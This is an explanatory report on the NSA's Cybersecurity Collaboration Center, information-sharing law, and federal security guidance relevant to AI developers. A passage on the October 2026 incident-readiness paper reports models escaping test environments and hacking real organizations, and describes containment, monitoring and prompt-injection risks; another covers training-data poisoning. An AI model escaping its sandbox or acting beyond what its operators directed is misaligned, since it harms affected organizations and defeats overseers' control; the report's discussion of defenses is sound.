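A company can qualify for the services through a Pentagon contract or subcontract. On the enrollment form, it gives the contract number and the code that identifies the company in government records. Once the center confirms that the company qualifies, the company signs what the NSA's leaflet calls a "DIB Framework agreement". The NSA says the process can take less than 30 minutes. Non-disclosure agreements cover all the partnerships, but neither the leaflet nor the services page gives their terms.

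A company that joins does not have to report break-ins to the center, according to NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services*, but it must still follow any reporting rules in its Pentagon contracts. The services can also help it meet some of the security requirements in those contracts, which gives a small supplier a reason to join even if it doubts that foreign spies would target it.

How much the NSA learns about a company depends on the service. For attack surface management, scanners examine machines that anyone on the internet could scan, although the finished report would be useful to an attacker. In threat intelligence collaboration, the NSA learns what the company's analysts choose to tell it.

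Protective DNS creates a more revealing record, a log of which domains a company's computers looked up and when. The log can reveal which suppliers and cloud services the company uses and which machine is behaving oddly, but it doesn't contain the emails or files the computers sent afterward. Security Magazine reported that the pilot team used these logs to find and remove malware on company networks and employees' devices. The team could therefore see enough detail to trace an infection to its source.

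It is less clear what the NSA receives now that a commercial provider runs the filter. The services page doesn't specify which logs the provider keeps, for how long, or whether NSA analysts can search them. In 2021 the NSA advised organizations choosing a protective DNS provider to understand "how the provider will use any customer data". A company joining the NSA's service should get that information in writing.

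The penetration test is the most intrusive service, since its software deliberately tries to reach sensitive data. The company runs the test and gets the results, which would show an attacker how to break in. The NSA has published the total number of flaws found in its pilot, so it must receive at least summary figures, but it has not said whether it also receives the details. None of the services, as the NSA describes them, lets NSA staff read a participant's email or browse its files at will.

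### Do AI developers qualify?

AI developers with Pentagon contracts qualify for the free services. In her August 2025 talk, Bickley said the firms that needed protection included AI companies whose models the Pentagon was adopting, commercial shippers, and foreign-owned utilities that serve American bases overseas.

A developer without a contract would need access to non-public Pentagon information to get the free services. If it provides services to defense companies, it might also be able to trade intelligence with the center, since the NSA's authority extends to those companies' technology suppliers. A developer with no such connection probably doesn't qualify, even if a foreign government wants to copy its model.

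The largest developers may not get everything free. *GovShield for Protective DNS*, a brochure from Akamai, a provider of the DNS filter, describes the filter as free to "small and medium-sized" contractors, but the NSA's services page doesn't mention that limit. The NSA also describes the penetration test as a tool for small businesses. A leading AI company probably already has a DNS filter and its own testers, so the main thing it could gain from the services is intelligence that the NSA doesn't publish.

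An AI developer would probably benefit more from exchanges like those SentinelOne has with the center. The NSA chooses the partners for these exchanges, and it might well want an AI developer, since AI developers can see how foreign hackers use their models.

### New leaders and fewer staff

The center's leadership changed twice between 2024 and 2026. Kristina Walter succeeded Adamski as chief in June 2024. Adamski, by then the top civilian at the military's Cyber Command, left the government a year later, as Nextgov's *Cyber Command executive director departs for expected role in private sector* (2025) reported. In mid-2026 the agency chose Bruce Jones, a career NSA technical and operational leader, to run the center, according to The Record's *NSA selects new leads for key cybersecurity posts*. At about the same time, David Imbordino became the Cybersecurity Directorate's first permanent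 head in roughly a year.

The NSA shed around 2,000 people in 2025, according to Nextgov's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* (2025). That is about 5% of its staff, if a Maryland state document's 2024 figure of 39,000 civilian and military employees is accurate. The agency hasn't disclosed how many of them worked at the CCC. Losing experienced analysts could particularly hurt the center, because partners such as Guerrero-Saade rely on knowing whom to write to.

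The center kept operating through the upheaval. In mid-2026 Darren Turner, the NSA's executive director, said it was working with 1,900 private entities. The enrollment form was still online in September.

That month, the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, gave the agency 30 days to begin replacing its directorates with mission centers. Matishak reported that Rudd and his deputy knew the speed of the change would "break things". The last reorganization on this scale, about a decade ago, tried to merge the NSA's offensive and defensive staff, and many current and former officials regard it as a failure.

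Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, called the new overhaul "probably necessary" but said its success would depend on how the agency carried it out (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*). The NSA was recruiting again by November, according to Intelligence Online's *En parallèle de sa réorganisation, la NSA relance ses embauches* (2026). The agency has not announced how many of the new employees, if any, will go to the CCC.

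## What legal protection do companies have when they share information with the NSA?

Companies get most of their legal protection from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 ("CISA 2015", an abbreviation unrelated to the name of the agency CISA). The act covers technical information about hacking, such as indicators of compromise. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, it applies whether companies share with the government or with each other.

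The act has two weaknesses for the NSA's partners. Congress keeps renewing it for a few months at a time and has sometimes let it lapse. Also, a company generally gets the act's immunity from lawsuits only if it sends information to the Department of Homeland Security, not directly to the NSA.

### What worries a general counsel

Suppose a company finds intruders in its network, and its engineers want to send the NSA their logs and the investigators' report. The company's general counsel has to consider who else might later use those records.

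**Antitrust claims.** Rivals who meet regularly and agree on how to design their products can look like a cartel. The ESF's work on the BIOS put HP and Dell in that position. The 2015 act exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange indicators or defensive measures, or help each other deal with a threat. It doesn't let them exchange prices, customer lists or competitive plans. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had announced in 2014 that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A joint decision to redesign a product is less clearly covered than an exchange of suspicious domain names.

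**Freedom of information requests.** Once a company gives the government a document, a reporter or competitor can ask for it. The 2015 act exempts the indicators that companies share, and agencies can also withhold trade secrets and classified material. The NSA can also use a 1959 law that lets it keep its activities secret. A federal appeals court relied on that law in 2012 in letting the agency neither confirm nor deny a relationship with Google. But the law protects the NSA's secrets, and a company can't count on the agency to use it for the company's benefit. For example, General Alexander's emails with Google's executives became public despite the law.

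The act stops federal and state agencies from using shared indicators to take enforcement action over a company's lawful activities, although they may use them when writing cybersecurity rules. It also protects a company from being sued for sharing, but not for the break-in itself, so customers can still sue over their stolen data. Regulators can also still use their own powers to demand the same logs from the company.

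**Loss of privilege.** Companies often have their lawyers commission the investigation of a break-in so that the report counts as confidential legal work. Showing the report to an outsider can forfeit that privilege, and opposing lawyers may then be able to demand the report. Under the act, a company does not waive privilege by giving the federal government indicators or defensive measures. Because the protection is limited to those categories, the cautious course is to share only the technical details and withhold the lawyers' analysis.

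The condition on immunity is awkward for the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center (CCC). A company that reports a new indicator electronically normally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's system to be immune from lawsuits. The department then passes the indicator to other agencies, including the NSA, and the company may discuss it with them afterward. If an engineer instead posts a new indicator in a Slack channel shared with the NSA, the company should keep the act's protections on disclosure and privilege but probably not the immunity. Congress passed the act two years after the Snowden leaks and evidently wanted companies to report to a civilian agency first. It allowed the president to designate a second agency to receive reports, but excluded the NSA.

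The CCC's non-disclosure agreements may fill some of these gaps by limiting what the NSA does with a company's information. But they could not stop a customer or shareholder from suing, because customers and shareholders never signed them.

### What CIPAC did for closed meetings

The Federal Advisory Committee Act normally requires a group that gives federal officials collective advice to meet in public, announce its meetings in advance and make its papers available. CISA (2024) explained that the law applies when officials meet regularly with the same outsiders to seek consensus recommendations. It doesn't apply to meetings held only to give briefings.

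The ESF's classified warnings to chief executives might therefore have been legal without any special arrangement. But engineers and officials on its panels met repeatedly to agree on recommendations, so without an exemption they might have had to discuss unfixed flaws in meetings open to the public.

The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) provided the exemption from the open-meeting law. The Department of Homeland Security's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council* (2006), the notice that created it, explained that the law allowed some closed meetings, but only with 15 days' notice, which was too long to wait in an emergency. Officials also feared lawsuits over whether a given meeting qualified to be closed. Congress had given the Secretary of Homeland Security power to exempt advisory committees from the law altogether, and the department used that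 power for the first time to create CIPAC. The ESF then met under CIPAC as a "cross-sector" working group, with members from more than one industry.

Press accounts often credit CIPAC with much more than this. A former official told CyberScoop, in *Sources*, that it gave companies a "liability shield" when they spoke to many agencies and companies at once, and that the 2015 act covered only "one to one" conversations. HIPAA Journal wrote that CIPAC let executives discuss incidents in groups "without antitrust or regulatory exposure."

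The founding documents contain no such protection. The 2006 notice and the Department of Homeland Security's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2022) both grant an exemption from the open-meeting law, but the charter leaves CIPAC's records subject to freedom of information requests. Companies that wanted to protect a document had to mark it and rely on some other law. The charter also barred participants from sharing what they had heard with the press or public without written permission, but that rule is no defense to a lawsuit.

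The 2022 charter ran for two years, so a renewed version was presumably in force when CIPAC ended. The renewed charter is unlikely to have added immunity, since the secretary could waive the open-meeting law but not antitrust law or other people's right to sue. The "one to one" claim also seems wrong, because the 2015 act covers companies sharing among themselves.

Executives may have come to credit CIPAC with every protection they had in its meetings. The 2015 act would have covered much of what they shared there. Some would have been covered by a 2002 law on infrastructure information, which the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Security-Related Information* lists among the laws that exempt documents from disclosure. The electricity, oil and gas associations were more precise in a letter reproduced by GPA Midstream (2025), which asked the government to preserve the exemptions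 from the open-meeting law.

### The end of CIPAC, and its successor

Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, ended CIPAC in March 2025. On a March 14 call, CISA told members that it planned to "get the same authorities through some other name," according to Hogan Lovells' *CISA reevaluating its critical infrastructure public-private partnership*. Replacing CIPAC took more than 15 months.

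In the meantime, the oil and gas industry stopped giving the government its cyber working group's findings, according to FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026). Smart Cities Dive reported that representatives of several industries said their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive issues with officials. The loss of CIPAC therefore reduced information sharing, even if companies were partly mistaken about what it had given them.

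The CCC could continue after CIPAC ended because most of its work is not advisory. For example, an NSA analyst who asks a security company about a suspicious server isn't seeking a consensus recommendation from a group. But *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a CyberScoop article by a former CISA employee, argued that neither the CCC nor similar centers replaced CIPAC's standing councils, where whole industries worked out advice to the government.

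The department established ANCHOR-CI on July 1, 2026, with the same exemption from the open-meeting law. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* described the exemption as a key difference from CIPAC, which is puzzling because CIPAC had it for 19 years.

Industry's reception of ANCHOR-CI was mixed. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the health sector's information-sharing center, told Smart Cities Dive that the government still had to address the "legal exposures" that stop companies from talking about sensitive incidents. Jennifer Lyn Walker, of the water sector's equivalent center, was also concerned about the lack of liability protections. But FDD wrote that ANCHOR-CI preserved CIPAC's legal protections. FDD seems more accurate, at least about the protections that CIPAC's own documents granted. Weiss is right that companies face legal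 risks, but restoring the old charter wouldn't remove them.

A bigger change is that CISA's director now approves every member, whereas industries used to choose their own representatives. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* points out that the new notice also omits many of the old charter's rules on ethics, membership lists and record-keeping, apparently leaving them for later bylaws. Until those appear, a company can't be sure what records of its remarks the government will keep.

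The new structure, ANCHOR-CI, could suit AI developers better than CIPAC did. Under CIPAC, a company outside the recognized councils could attend as an invited expert but could not help form recommendations. ANCHOR-CI allows councils for industries that serve many sectors, and HSToday mentions data center operators and advanced technology firms among the companies that previously did not clearly fit into any council.

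### The sharing act's repeated expirations

Congress set the 2015 act to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on September 30, 2025, just before a government shutdown. Companies could still share information after that, but the act protected only what they had shared before the lapse. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) quotes Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs, who said some organizations paused their sharing programs entirely but didn't say how many.

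The bill that reopened the government revived the act on November 12, 2025, but only through January 30, 2026. Cybersecurity Dive noted at the time that companies that had stopped sharing might not want to resume with another deadline so close. The act lapsed again in January, and President Trump signed the next renewal on February 3. According to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, that renewal was retroactive to the original expiration, so it should also protect what companies shared during the gaps. But a lawyer deciding whether to approve an exchange in October 2025 could not have known that Congress would later restore the protection retroactively.

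Another stopgap moved the act's expiration date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. On December 8, while the act was still in force, the House introduced a spending bill that would extend it again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House spending*).

Few people in Washington oppose the act itself. The Trump administration wants a multi-year renewal. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported in November that business groups were asking for ten years. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, the outgoing chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, who insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Democrats take over the committee in 2027, which may make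 a long renewal easier.

### Does the act cover theft of weights, or distillation?

The act covers attempts by hackers to steal model weights. It defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through a computer system that may lead to an unauthorized effort to harm the security or confidentiality of the system or its data. Weights are data, and copying them without permission breaches their confidentiality. A developer could share the intruders' methods, the flaw they exploited, the addresses they connected to and a description of what they took. It would first have to remove personal information that it knew had no direct connection to the threat.

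The act's protection is less clear when the threat is an insider. If an employee copies weights to an outside server, the technical traces of the transfer probably qualify for protection. A manager's suspicion that a foreign intelligence service has recruited the employee is not a technical indicator, so the act probably doesn't protect a company that reports it. The company would do better to have its employment lawyers review the suspicion and then take it to the FBI.

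Distillation is the most doubtful case because the copier may only be asking questions and saving the answers, which is what the service sells. The act also excludes conduct that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service." That exclusion seems to apply to someone with an ordinary consumer account who breaks a rule against training other models on the answers and does nothing else.

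Large distillation campaigns usually involve more than that. If the copiers use stolen accounts, disguise their location to get around a ban, or trick the model into revealing reasoning that the developer hides, the developer can argue that they defeated a security control. Business customers sign commercial terms, so the consumer exclusion may not apply to them. Still, a careful lawyer would want to settle whether the act applies before sending the NSA a list of suspicious accounts. If it doesn't, the developer loses the antitrust exemption for sharing information with rivals, and privacy laws may restrict what it can tell the government about its customers. Congress could clarify the act by adding a sentence or two in the next long-term renewal.

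### The 2026 executive order and Australia's rule

The executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, covers a different kind of sharing, in which developers voluntarily give the government early access to their most capable models. In it, the president told the NSA and other agencies to make that access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure.

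The agencies have to define "appropriate." The order creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court, so a developer would need the terms in a signed agreement. Existing law would also give it some protection, since a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without authorization commits a crime. But the 2015 act's limits on regulators wouldn't apply to what officials learned by testing an unreleased model, because the model is not a threat indicator. The agencies could write a similar limit themselves under the word "use" in the order.

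Since late 2024, Australian law has included a "limited use" rule for information that companies voluntarily give the Australian Signals Directorate, the NSA's Australian counterpart, about a cyber incident. The directorate can use the information to help the victim and warn others, but neither the directorate nor any agency it shares the information with may use it to investigate or punish the company for most breaches of the law. Courts generally can't admit the information as evidence against the company, and the company keeps its legal privilege. But the rule doesn't block criminal investigations, and a regulator can still get the same facts by asking the company directly.

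The Australian rule would suit a company that wants to call a signals intelligence agency in the first hours of a break-in. It protects the company's account of the incident as well as the technical indicators, even if the company shares them directly with the agency.

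## What guidance have the forums published, and is it used?

Between May 2021 and July 2024, the Enduring Security Framework (ESF) published 16 guidance papers, half of them about mobile networks. The NSA's AI center has published papers with other agencies since 2024. Much of the advice is more specific than the titles suggest. But there is little public evidence that companies changed anything because of it, and they have no duty to follow it or to report whether they did.

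### How the ESF makes a paper

The ESF's steering group sets the broad aims, and a panel of specialists does the research and writing. Sometimes the government assigns the subject. For example, after the White House issued a national strategy on 5G security, the government told the ESF to identify threats to 5G networks and ways to counter them. The resulting papers took two years, according to the ESF's booklet.

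NSA's *Enduring Security Framework (ESF)* lists the coordinating councils of three industries, alongside the sponsoring departments, among the bodies that charter the forum. Company engineers also help write and edit the papers, but only the agencies sign them. The ESF's best-known guide, on software security, credits the NSA, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and names no company as an author. So a reader can't tell whether a recommendation came from an intelligence analyst or from a company that sells the recommended tool.

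The ESF has never explained why it first put its name on a public product in May 2021. The most likely reason is that 5G advice had to reach many companies outside the forum. A handful of manufacturers could protect the BIOS after private meetings, but a 5G network depends on carriers, cloud providers and equipment makers around the world. The NSA had also become more open since creating its Cybersecurity Directorate in 2019. The booklet calls the May 2021 paper the first "publicly attributed" product, so some earlier work may have appeared under another body's name.

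That first paper examined threats from technical standards, suppliers and network design, according to CISA's *Potential Threat Vectors to 5G Infrastructure* (2021). A four-part series on the cloud systems behind 5G followed. Vumetric's *NSA and CISA share guidance on securing 5G cloud infrastructure* (2021) lists cloud providers, equipment vendors and mobile operators as the series' intended readers. The table is based on the list in CISA's *Enduring Security Framework (ESF)* but omits the leaflets and teaching aids.

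| Date | Subject | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Threats to 5G networks | Government and companies planning 5G networks |
| October to December 2021 | Cloud systems that run 5G networks (four papers) | Cloud providers, equipment vendors, mobile operators |
| September 2022 | Open RAN, which lets operators mix radio equipment from different vendors | Mobile operators and equipment vendors |
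| September to November 2022 | The software supply chain (three papers) | Developers, suppliers and customers, with one paper for each |
| December 2022 and July 2023 | 5G slicing, which divides one network into several virtual ones (two papers) | Companies that design and run the networks |
| March and October 2023 | Identity management, meaning accounts, logins and access rights (two papers) | Administrators, then developers and vendors |
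| November and December 2023 | Open-source software and software bills of materials, which list a program's components (two papers) | Software buyers, developers and suppliers |
| July 2024 | US participation in setting technical standards | Government and companies that work with standards bodies |

The ESF also planned work on edge computing (processing data close to the device that produces it), but CISA's list includes no paper on that topic or on artificial intelligence.

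### What the software guide tells a company to do

The Enduring Security Framework's *Securing the Software Supply Chain* (2022), the first of the three supply chain papers, is the guide for developers. The panel wrote it after the SolarWinds hack, in which spies altered the company's program during the build, the step that turns source code into a finished product. The code in the company's archive looked clean, and the finished update carried a valid digital signature.

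Suppose a company that makes a similar network management program wants to follow the guide. Its senior engineers first write a threat model, a description of where an attacker could get in. At least two independent engineers approve it, and the team updates it at least once a year.

An engineer who wants to change the code then has to log in with a second factor, such as a security key. A colleague reviews the change, and the system records who reviewed it and which product requirement it serves. The code moves from a working copy to a test copy and then to a production copy, which only a small group can open. The engineer can't read email on the same computer, which ideally has no internet access.

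The company builds the program on a network that is completely separate from its office network, and it logs every access. It signs the finished product on another, physically isolated part of the network, where more than one person must approve access. Before shipping, it scans the package for unexpected components. It also hires or assigns someone to attack the product at least once a year.

The panel labeled two further measures advanced. In a hermetic build, the company declares every input beforehand and cuts off network access while the build runs. In a reproducible build, the same inputs always produce the same file, bit for bit. A company can then build its program in two separate environments and compare the results. If they differ, someone may have tampered with one of them. This check would have had a good chance of catching the SolarWinds hackers if they had not broken into both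 environments.

These steps are specific enough for an auditor to check. They are also expensive, because a company needs separate networks, spare build systems and enough senior staff to review one another's work. A ten-person supplier could manage the second factor and the code reviews but probably not much more.

Other passages are much vaguer. Build systems should be "completely locked down", and a product is ready for release when it has no "unacceptable" vulnerabilities. The panel also asked only for a "best effort" at cutting off the network during a hermetic build, and accepted that this might not stop a determined adversary, which is odd in a guide prompted by Russian intelligence activity. The passage closely follows the wording of SLSA, a supply chain security framework that began at Google, so the panel may have borrowed it.

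The guide also covers insider threats, warning that a foreign state could exploit an engineer's debts, drug use or failing relationship. Most of its remedies are for engineers who slip malicious code into a product, whereas an AI developer may worry more about engineers who steal model weights. The separate networks, access logs and multi-person approvals it recommends would help with both. Reproducible builds would be harder to adapt, because large training runs rarely produce identical weights twice.

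### Which AI guidance is for companies that train models?

The NSA has joined in four main papers on AI security, and they have different readers.

The NSA published the earliest, *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, in November 2023 with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, CISA and 20 other international partners. It is for companies that train or deploy models, and it covers design, development, deployment and operation. It is fairly general because it had to suit so many signatories and readers.

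The AI Security Center published its first paper, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, in April 2024. According to the NSA's fiscal 2024 report, the paper was for defense suppliers and owners of national security systems who run AI that someone else developed. A bank or hospital that runs a model on its own machines could also use it. A customer who only sends questions to a developer's online service has little use for it, because the developer controls the machines.

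The deployment paper nevertheless has the most direct advice on protecting weights. It recommends keeping them in a separate, tightly restricted part of the network or in special security hardware, and hardening every interface that gives access to them. A frontier developer needs the same protections for its own copies, but must also let hundreds of researchers work with them.

The AI data security paper of May 2025 applies to both groups because it covers the data used to train AI systems and to operate them. One risk it covers is poisoning, which means planting false or malicious material in training data. Some large datasets are only lists of web addresses. An attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and replace its contents, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterward gets the new version. The agencies recommended that whoever compiles such a dataset attach a cryptographic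 fingerprint to each item, so developers can check that it hasn't changed. They also recommended digital signatures and records of where data came from. These measures help developers trust their data but do little to stop a spy from copying the finished model.

NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* on October 16, 2026, mainly for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and hacked real organizations or websites. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called the paper the government's most detailed security guidance for such environments.

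The paper recommends ten practices, from preparing for an incident to reporting it. A developer should block an agent's network access except to approved addresses, and route that traffic through a monitored gateway. It should discard test machines after one use and keep agents from communicating outside the intended channels. It should also assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in its security. If an agent gets out, the developer needs a way to stop it quickly and evidence of what it did.

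Some of this guidance conflicts with what developers do. Chris Painter, president of the AI testing group METR, told Congress in October that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson notes that the agencies warned against relying on AI systems alone. The agencies also wanted outside auditors, and wanted executives to understand the risks before deciding to restart a project. Following this advice would require developers to change their staffing as well as their software.

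The October paper is about models that misbehave on their own. It defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. If a foreign spy hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them, that is not mainly a control incident. Even so, one of the paper's practices is for companies to find and restrict the channels through which someone or something could copy the weights, and a spy might use the same channels as an escaping model.

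NSA (2026) recommended the paper's practices to a much wider audience than the paper was written for. It urged every organization that uses AI to adopt them, and called them particularly crucial for people defending national security systems and military suppliers. A supplier that uses a chatbot to draft proposals has no reason to build a disposable test network. If it runs its own model, the 2024 deployment paper would be a better place to start.

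None of the four papers is mainly about protecting a frontier developer from foreign spies. The NSA's September 2026 warning about Chinese distillation was closer to that subject.

### Advice and orders

In fiscal 2024 the NSA published 43 cybersecurity reports, most of them jointly with other agencies or allies. Companies don't have to follow any of them, and the software guide carries a disclaimer that it is "advisory in nature" and is not compliance or legal advice.

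The directives for national security systems, by contrast, are binding on the people who run those systems. Along with its directives that year, the NSA sent these operators three memoranda and 12 notes about urgent flaws that fell short of an emergency. A frontier developer's training cluster normally isn't a national security system, so the directives don't apply to it. They could apply to a copy of the developer's model on a classified military network, where the system's owner would probably pass the required work to the developer by contract.

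The NSA can also influence commercial products through purchasing. It runs a program that tests products for use in national security systems. In fiscal 2024, the program published seven new "protection profiles", each a list of security requirements for one type of product. Vendors that want to sell products for these systems have a strong reason to meet the requirements. The software guide mentions the profiles, but most of its own recommendations have no comparable test.

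### Does anyone use the guidance?

The ESF's strongest claim of influence is that its software series "provided guidance to NIST", but most of the visible influence went from NIST to the ESF. The ESF panel matched its recommendations, item by item, to NIST's Secure Software Development Framework. The final version of that framework came out in February 2022, seven months before the ESF guide, so the guide could not have shaped it, though ESF members may have advised NIST privately before then.

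The purchasing rule that followed also relied on NIST. In September 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to get software makers to state that they followed NIST's practices. It withdrew that requirement in January 2026. A company that had followed the ESF guide would have found the statement easier to sign, but it could also have worked directly from NIST's framework.

CISA (2022) encouraged software buyers, suppliers and network operators to consider the guide's recommendations. Apparently nobody has published a survey of how many did. There is also no well-documented case of a vendor changing a product because of an ESF paper, at least since the BIOS work.

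Most public reactions came from companies that sell security tools. ReversingLabs thought the guide might be the government's most significant statement on software supply chains, though it noted that the agencies had released the guide just before a holiday weekend. Snyk's *Response to the Enduring Security Framework guide for developers* doubted that most developers would read a 64-page PDF with two pages of acronyms. It contrasted the guide with shorter documents that had become popular, such as the OWASP Top Ten, a list of common security risks in web applications.

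A long checklist may suit the security managers and executives who decide whether to build a separate engineering network, even if Snyk is probably right about individual programmers. A manager asking for the money can point to a document from three federal agencies. A customer can copy a recommendation into a contract, a use the panel explicitly had in mind. Joint authorship also spares companies from reconciling different advice from the NSA and CISA, though nobody has measured any of these advantages.

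The stronger criticism is that little in the guide required a spy agency's help. The attacks it cites were already public, and much of its advice came from NIST and industry. Secret intelligence may have helped the panel choose the subject, but a reader who already followed the best industry practices would have learned little about what foreign hackers were planning. The guide is most useful to a company that hasn't yet adopted those practices.

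The October 2026 paper had less existing advice to draw on, so it may have more influence. Its definitions of an incident and a near-miss could give companies common terms for reporting them. But the agencies left a common severity scale for future work, so for now each developer has to devise its own, and two developers could rate similar incidents differently.

Notifying the government is another of the ten practices. A developer should check its legal position before doing so, because the 2015 information-sharing act covers threats to computer systems, but a control incident can be something else, such as an unauthorized payment.

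Parnes (2026) argued in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the paper leaves victims dangerously exposed. The paper tells developers to coordinate with affected parties and to set up a channel for outsiders' reports, but these practices are voluntary, so a hacked company can't compel a developer to do either.

Security vendors have already used the paper. Nozomi Networks' *Applying CAISSI Super Intelligence Incident Readiness Guidance to OT* (2026) matches the company's products for industrial systems to the paper's ten practices. This marketing spreads the advice but doesn't show that any AI developer has adopted it.

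NIST may give the October practices more lasting influence. Its November notice, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists an update to NIST's standard incident response guide and new resources for model developers as future work. Security teams and auditors already use that guide, so any of the practices NIST adds to it would reach companies that never read the NSA's papers.

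## What do the NSA's published engagement figures show?

The NSA's figures show that the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center (CCC) grew from a handful of partners to more than 1,300 in four years, but they show very little about how many break-ins it prevented. Most are output measures, which count activity such as companies signed up or suspicious domains blocked. An outcome measure would show whether security improved, for example whether hackers broke into fewer participating companies. The agency has published a few numbers that come close to measuring outcomes, mostly about whether companies fixed known flaws.

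The table shows the main figures. Those for 2021 come from an NSA press release on the center's first anniversary. The next two rows come from the agency's annual cybersecurity reviews, NSA (2022) and NSA (2023), and the last row comes from the fiscal 2024 review and a November 2024 leaflet. Exchanges are counted for a single year, while blocked threats are running totals.

| Year | Partners | Collaboration channels | Analytic exchanges | Companies using free services | Threats blocked by the DNS filter |
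|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Over 100 | Not given | "Thousands" | 40 | 6.5 million |
| 2022 | Over 300 | Not given | Over 10,000 | Over 150 | About 400 million |
| 2023 | Over 750 | Not given | Not given | Over 600 | 1 billion or 10 billion |
| Fiscal 2024 | Over 1,300 | Over 800 | About 35,000 | 1,000 | 4 billion |

The NSA does not appear to have published a year in review for fiscal 2025 or 2026. The cybersecurity news in its *Press Releases & Statements* from December 2025 to September 2026 includes warnings about Chinese and Russian hackers but no year in review. The center's home page had no partner or exchange figures in April 2026. The only newer count is Darren Turner's mid-2026 figure of 1,900 private entities. The gap may simply be due to the agency's staff cuts and leadership vacancies in 2025.

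### Who counts as a partner?

The NSA said in 2021 that the center had begun that year with "less than 10" partners, and in 2024 that the center had begun with one. Both can be true, but growth to 1,300 partners is 1,300-fold from one and about 140-fold from nine, so the multiples mean little.

Some of the agency's other growth rates are also imprecise. Rob Joyce, then head of the Cybersecurity Directorate, wrote in the 2023 review that partnerships had tripled that year, but they grew from 300 to 750, or two and a half times. He also wrote that enrollment had risen 400%, when an increase from 150 companies to 600 is a rise of 300%. Someone probably mistook a fourfold total for a 400% increase.

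The meaning of "partner" also seems to have changed. The 2023 total covered relationships "across industry and government", while the 2024 total covered only industry. In May 2024, NSA (2024) said that more than 1,000 partners, from major service providers to small businesses, had "signed up for CCC services". Many of the 1,300 partners are therefore presumably among the 1,000 companies that get free services. The total counts a small manufacturer that turned on the DNS filter in 15 minutes the same as a cloud provider whose analysts talk to the NSA every day.

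Even if all 1,300 partners are defense companies, they make up at most 1.3% of the more than 100,000 companies in the defense industrial base. Snehal Antani, chief executive of the security firm Horizon3.ai, puts the base at about 300,000 companies, which would lower the share to 0.4%. Using Turner's figure of 1,900, the shares would be 1.9% and 0.6%.

Counting companies understates the center's reach, however, because in 2022 the big contractors among its partners accounted for 80% of the Pentagon's spending on acquisitions. That makes them sensible companies to protect first. But much of that money goes on to subcontractors, and a big contractor's partnership with the NSA doesn't protect its subcontractors' servers.

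The agency also estimated in 2022 that its partners reached 2 billion endpoints (devices such as laptops, phones and servers). It called the figure cumulative, so a laptop that runs one partner's operating system and another's antivirus program may count twice. The estimate also measures how many devices the partners could protect, not how many received a defense based on information from the NSA.

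The Enduring Security Framework (ESF) has a similar counting problem. The NSA said 62 industry partners helped with the forum's papers in 2023, but the ESF's chart appears to show 34 industry members that year. The larger number probably includes companies that contributed to a paper without joining the forum.

### How much contact is 35,000 exchanges?

The NSA counts an analytic exchange when it and a partner share threat information with each other, but its public reports don't define the term precisely. Joyce wrote in 2022 that the exchanges were "robust" and went both ways, and that the agency was not just "throwing our partners an IP address over our barbed-wire fences". A one-way warning therefore probably doesn't count, but a ten-minute chat might count the same as a two-month investigation.

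In fiscal 2024, the 35,000 exchanges among 1,300 partners averaged about 27 per partner, or one every two weeks, and about 44 for each of the 800 channels. Neither average is likely to describe a typical partner, but the NSA has not published the actual distribution. If 100 large partners, the number the center had early that year, took part in 90% of the exchanges, each would have had 315, more than one per working day, and the other 1,200 partners would have had about three each.

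The average number of exchanges per partner has also fallen. In 2022, there were 10,000 exchanges among 300 partners, or about 33 each. Relationships haven't necessarily weakened, since most of the new partners were probably small suppliers with little to report.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value. The center had more than 2,000 in the first four months of 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and American officials feared cyberattacks at home. That pace was well below its average for the year, although those months were surely among its most important.

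### What does a blocked threat amount to?

In fiscal 2024, the DNS filter blocked 3.4 million requests for the 20-odd suppliers to US forces in Europe. If there were exactly 20 companies, each averaged 170,000 blocks, 160,000 of them based on NSA indicators. Over a full year, 170,000 blocks is about 466 a day, or one every three minutes.

One infected computer at each company could have produced this figure, though it sounds like a constant attack. Malware often looks up its controllers' domain at regular intervals and keeps trying if it gets no answer. A machine that tries every three minutes makes about 175,000 lookups a year. The same total could also come from 20 infected machines at a single company, with almost no activity at the others.

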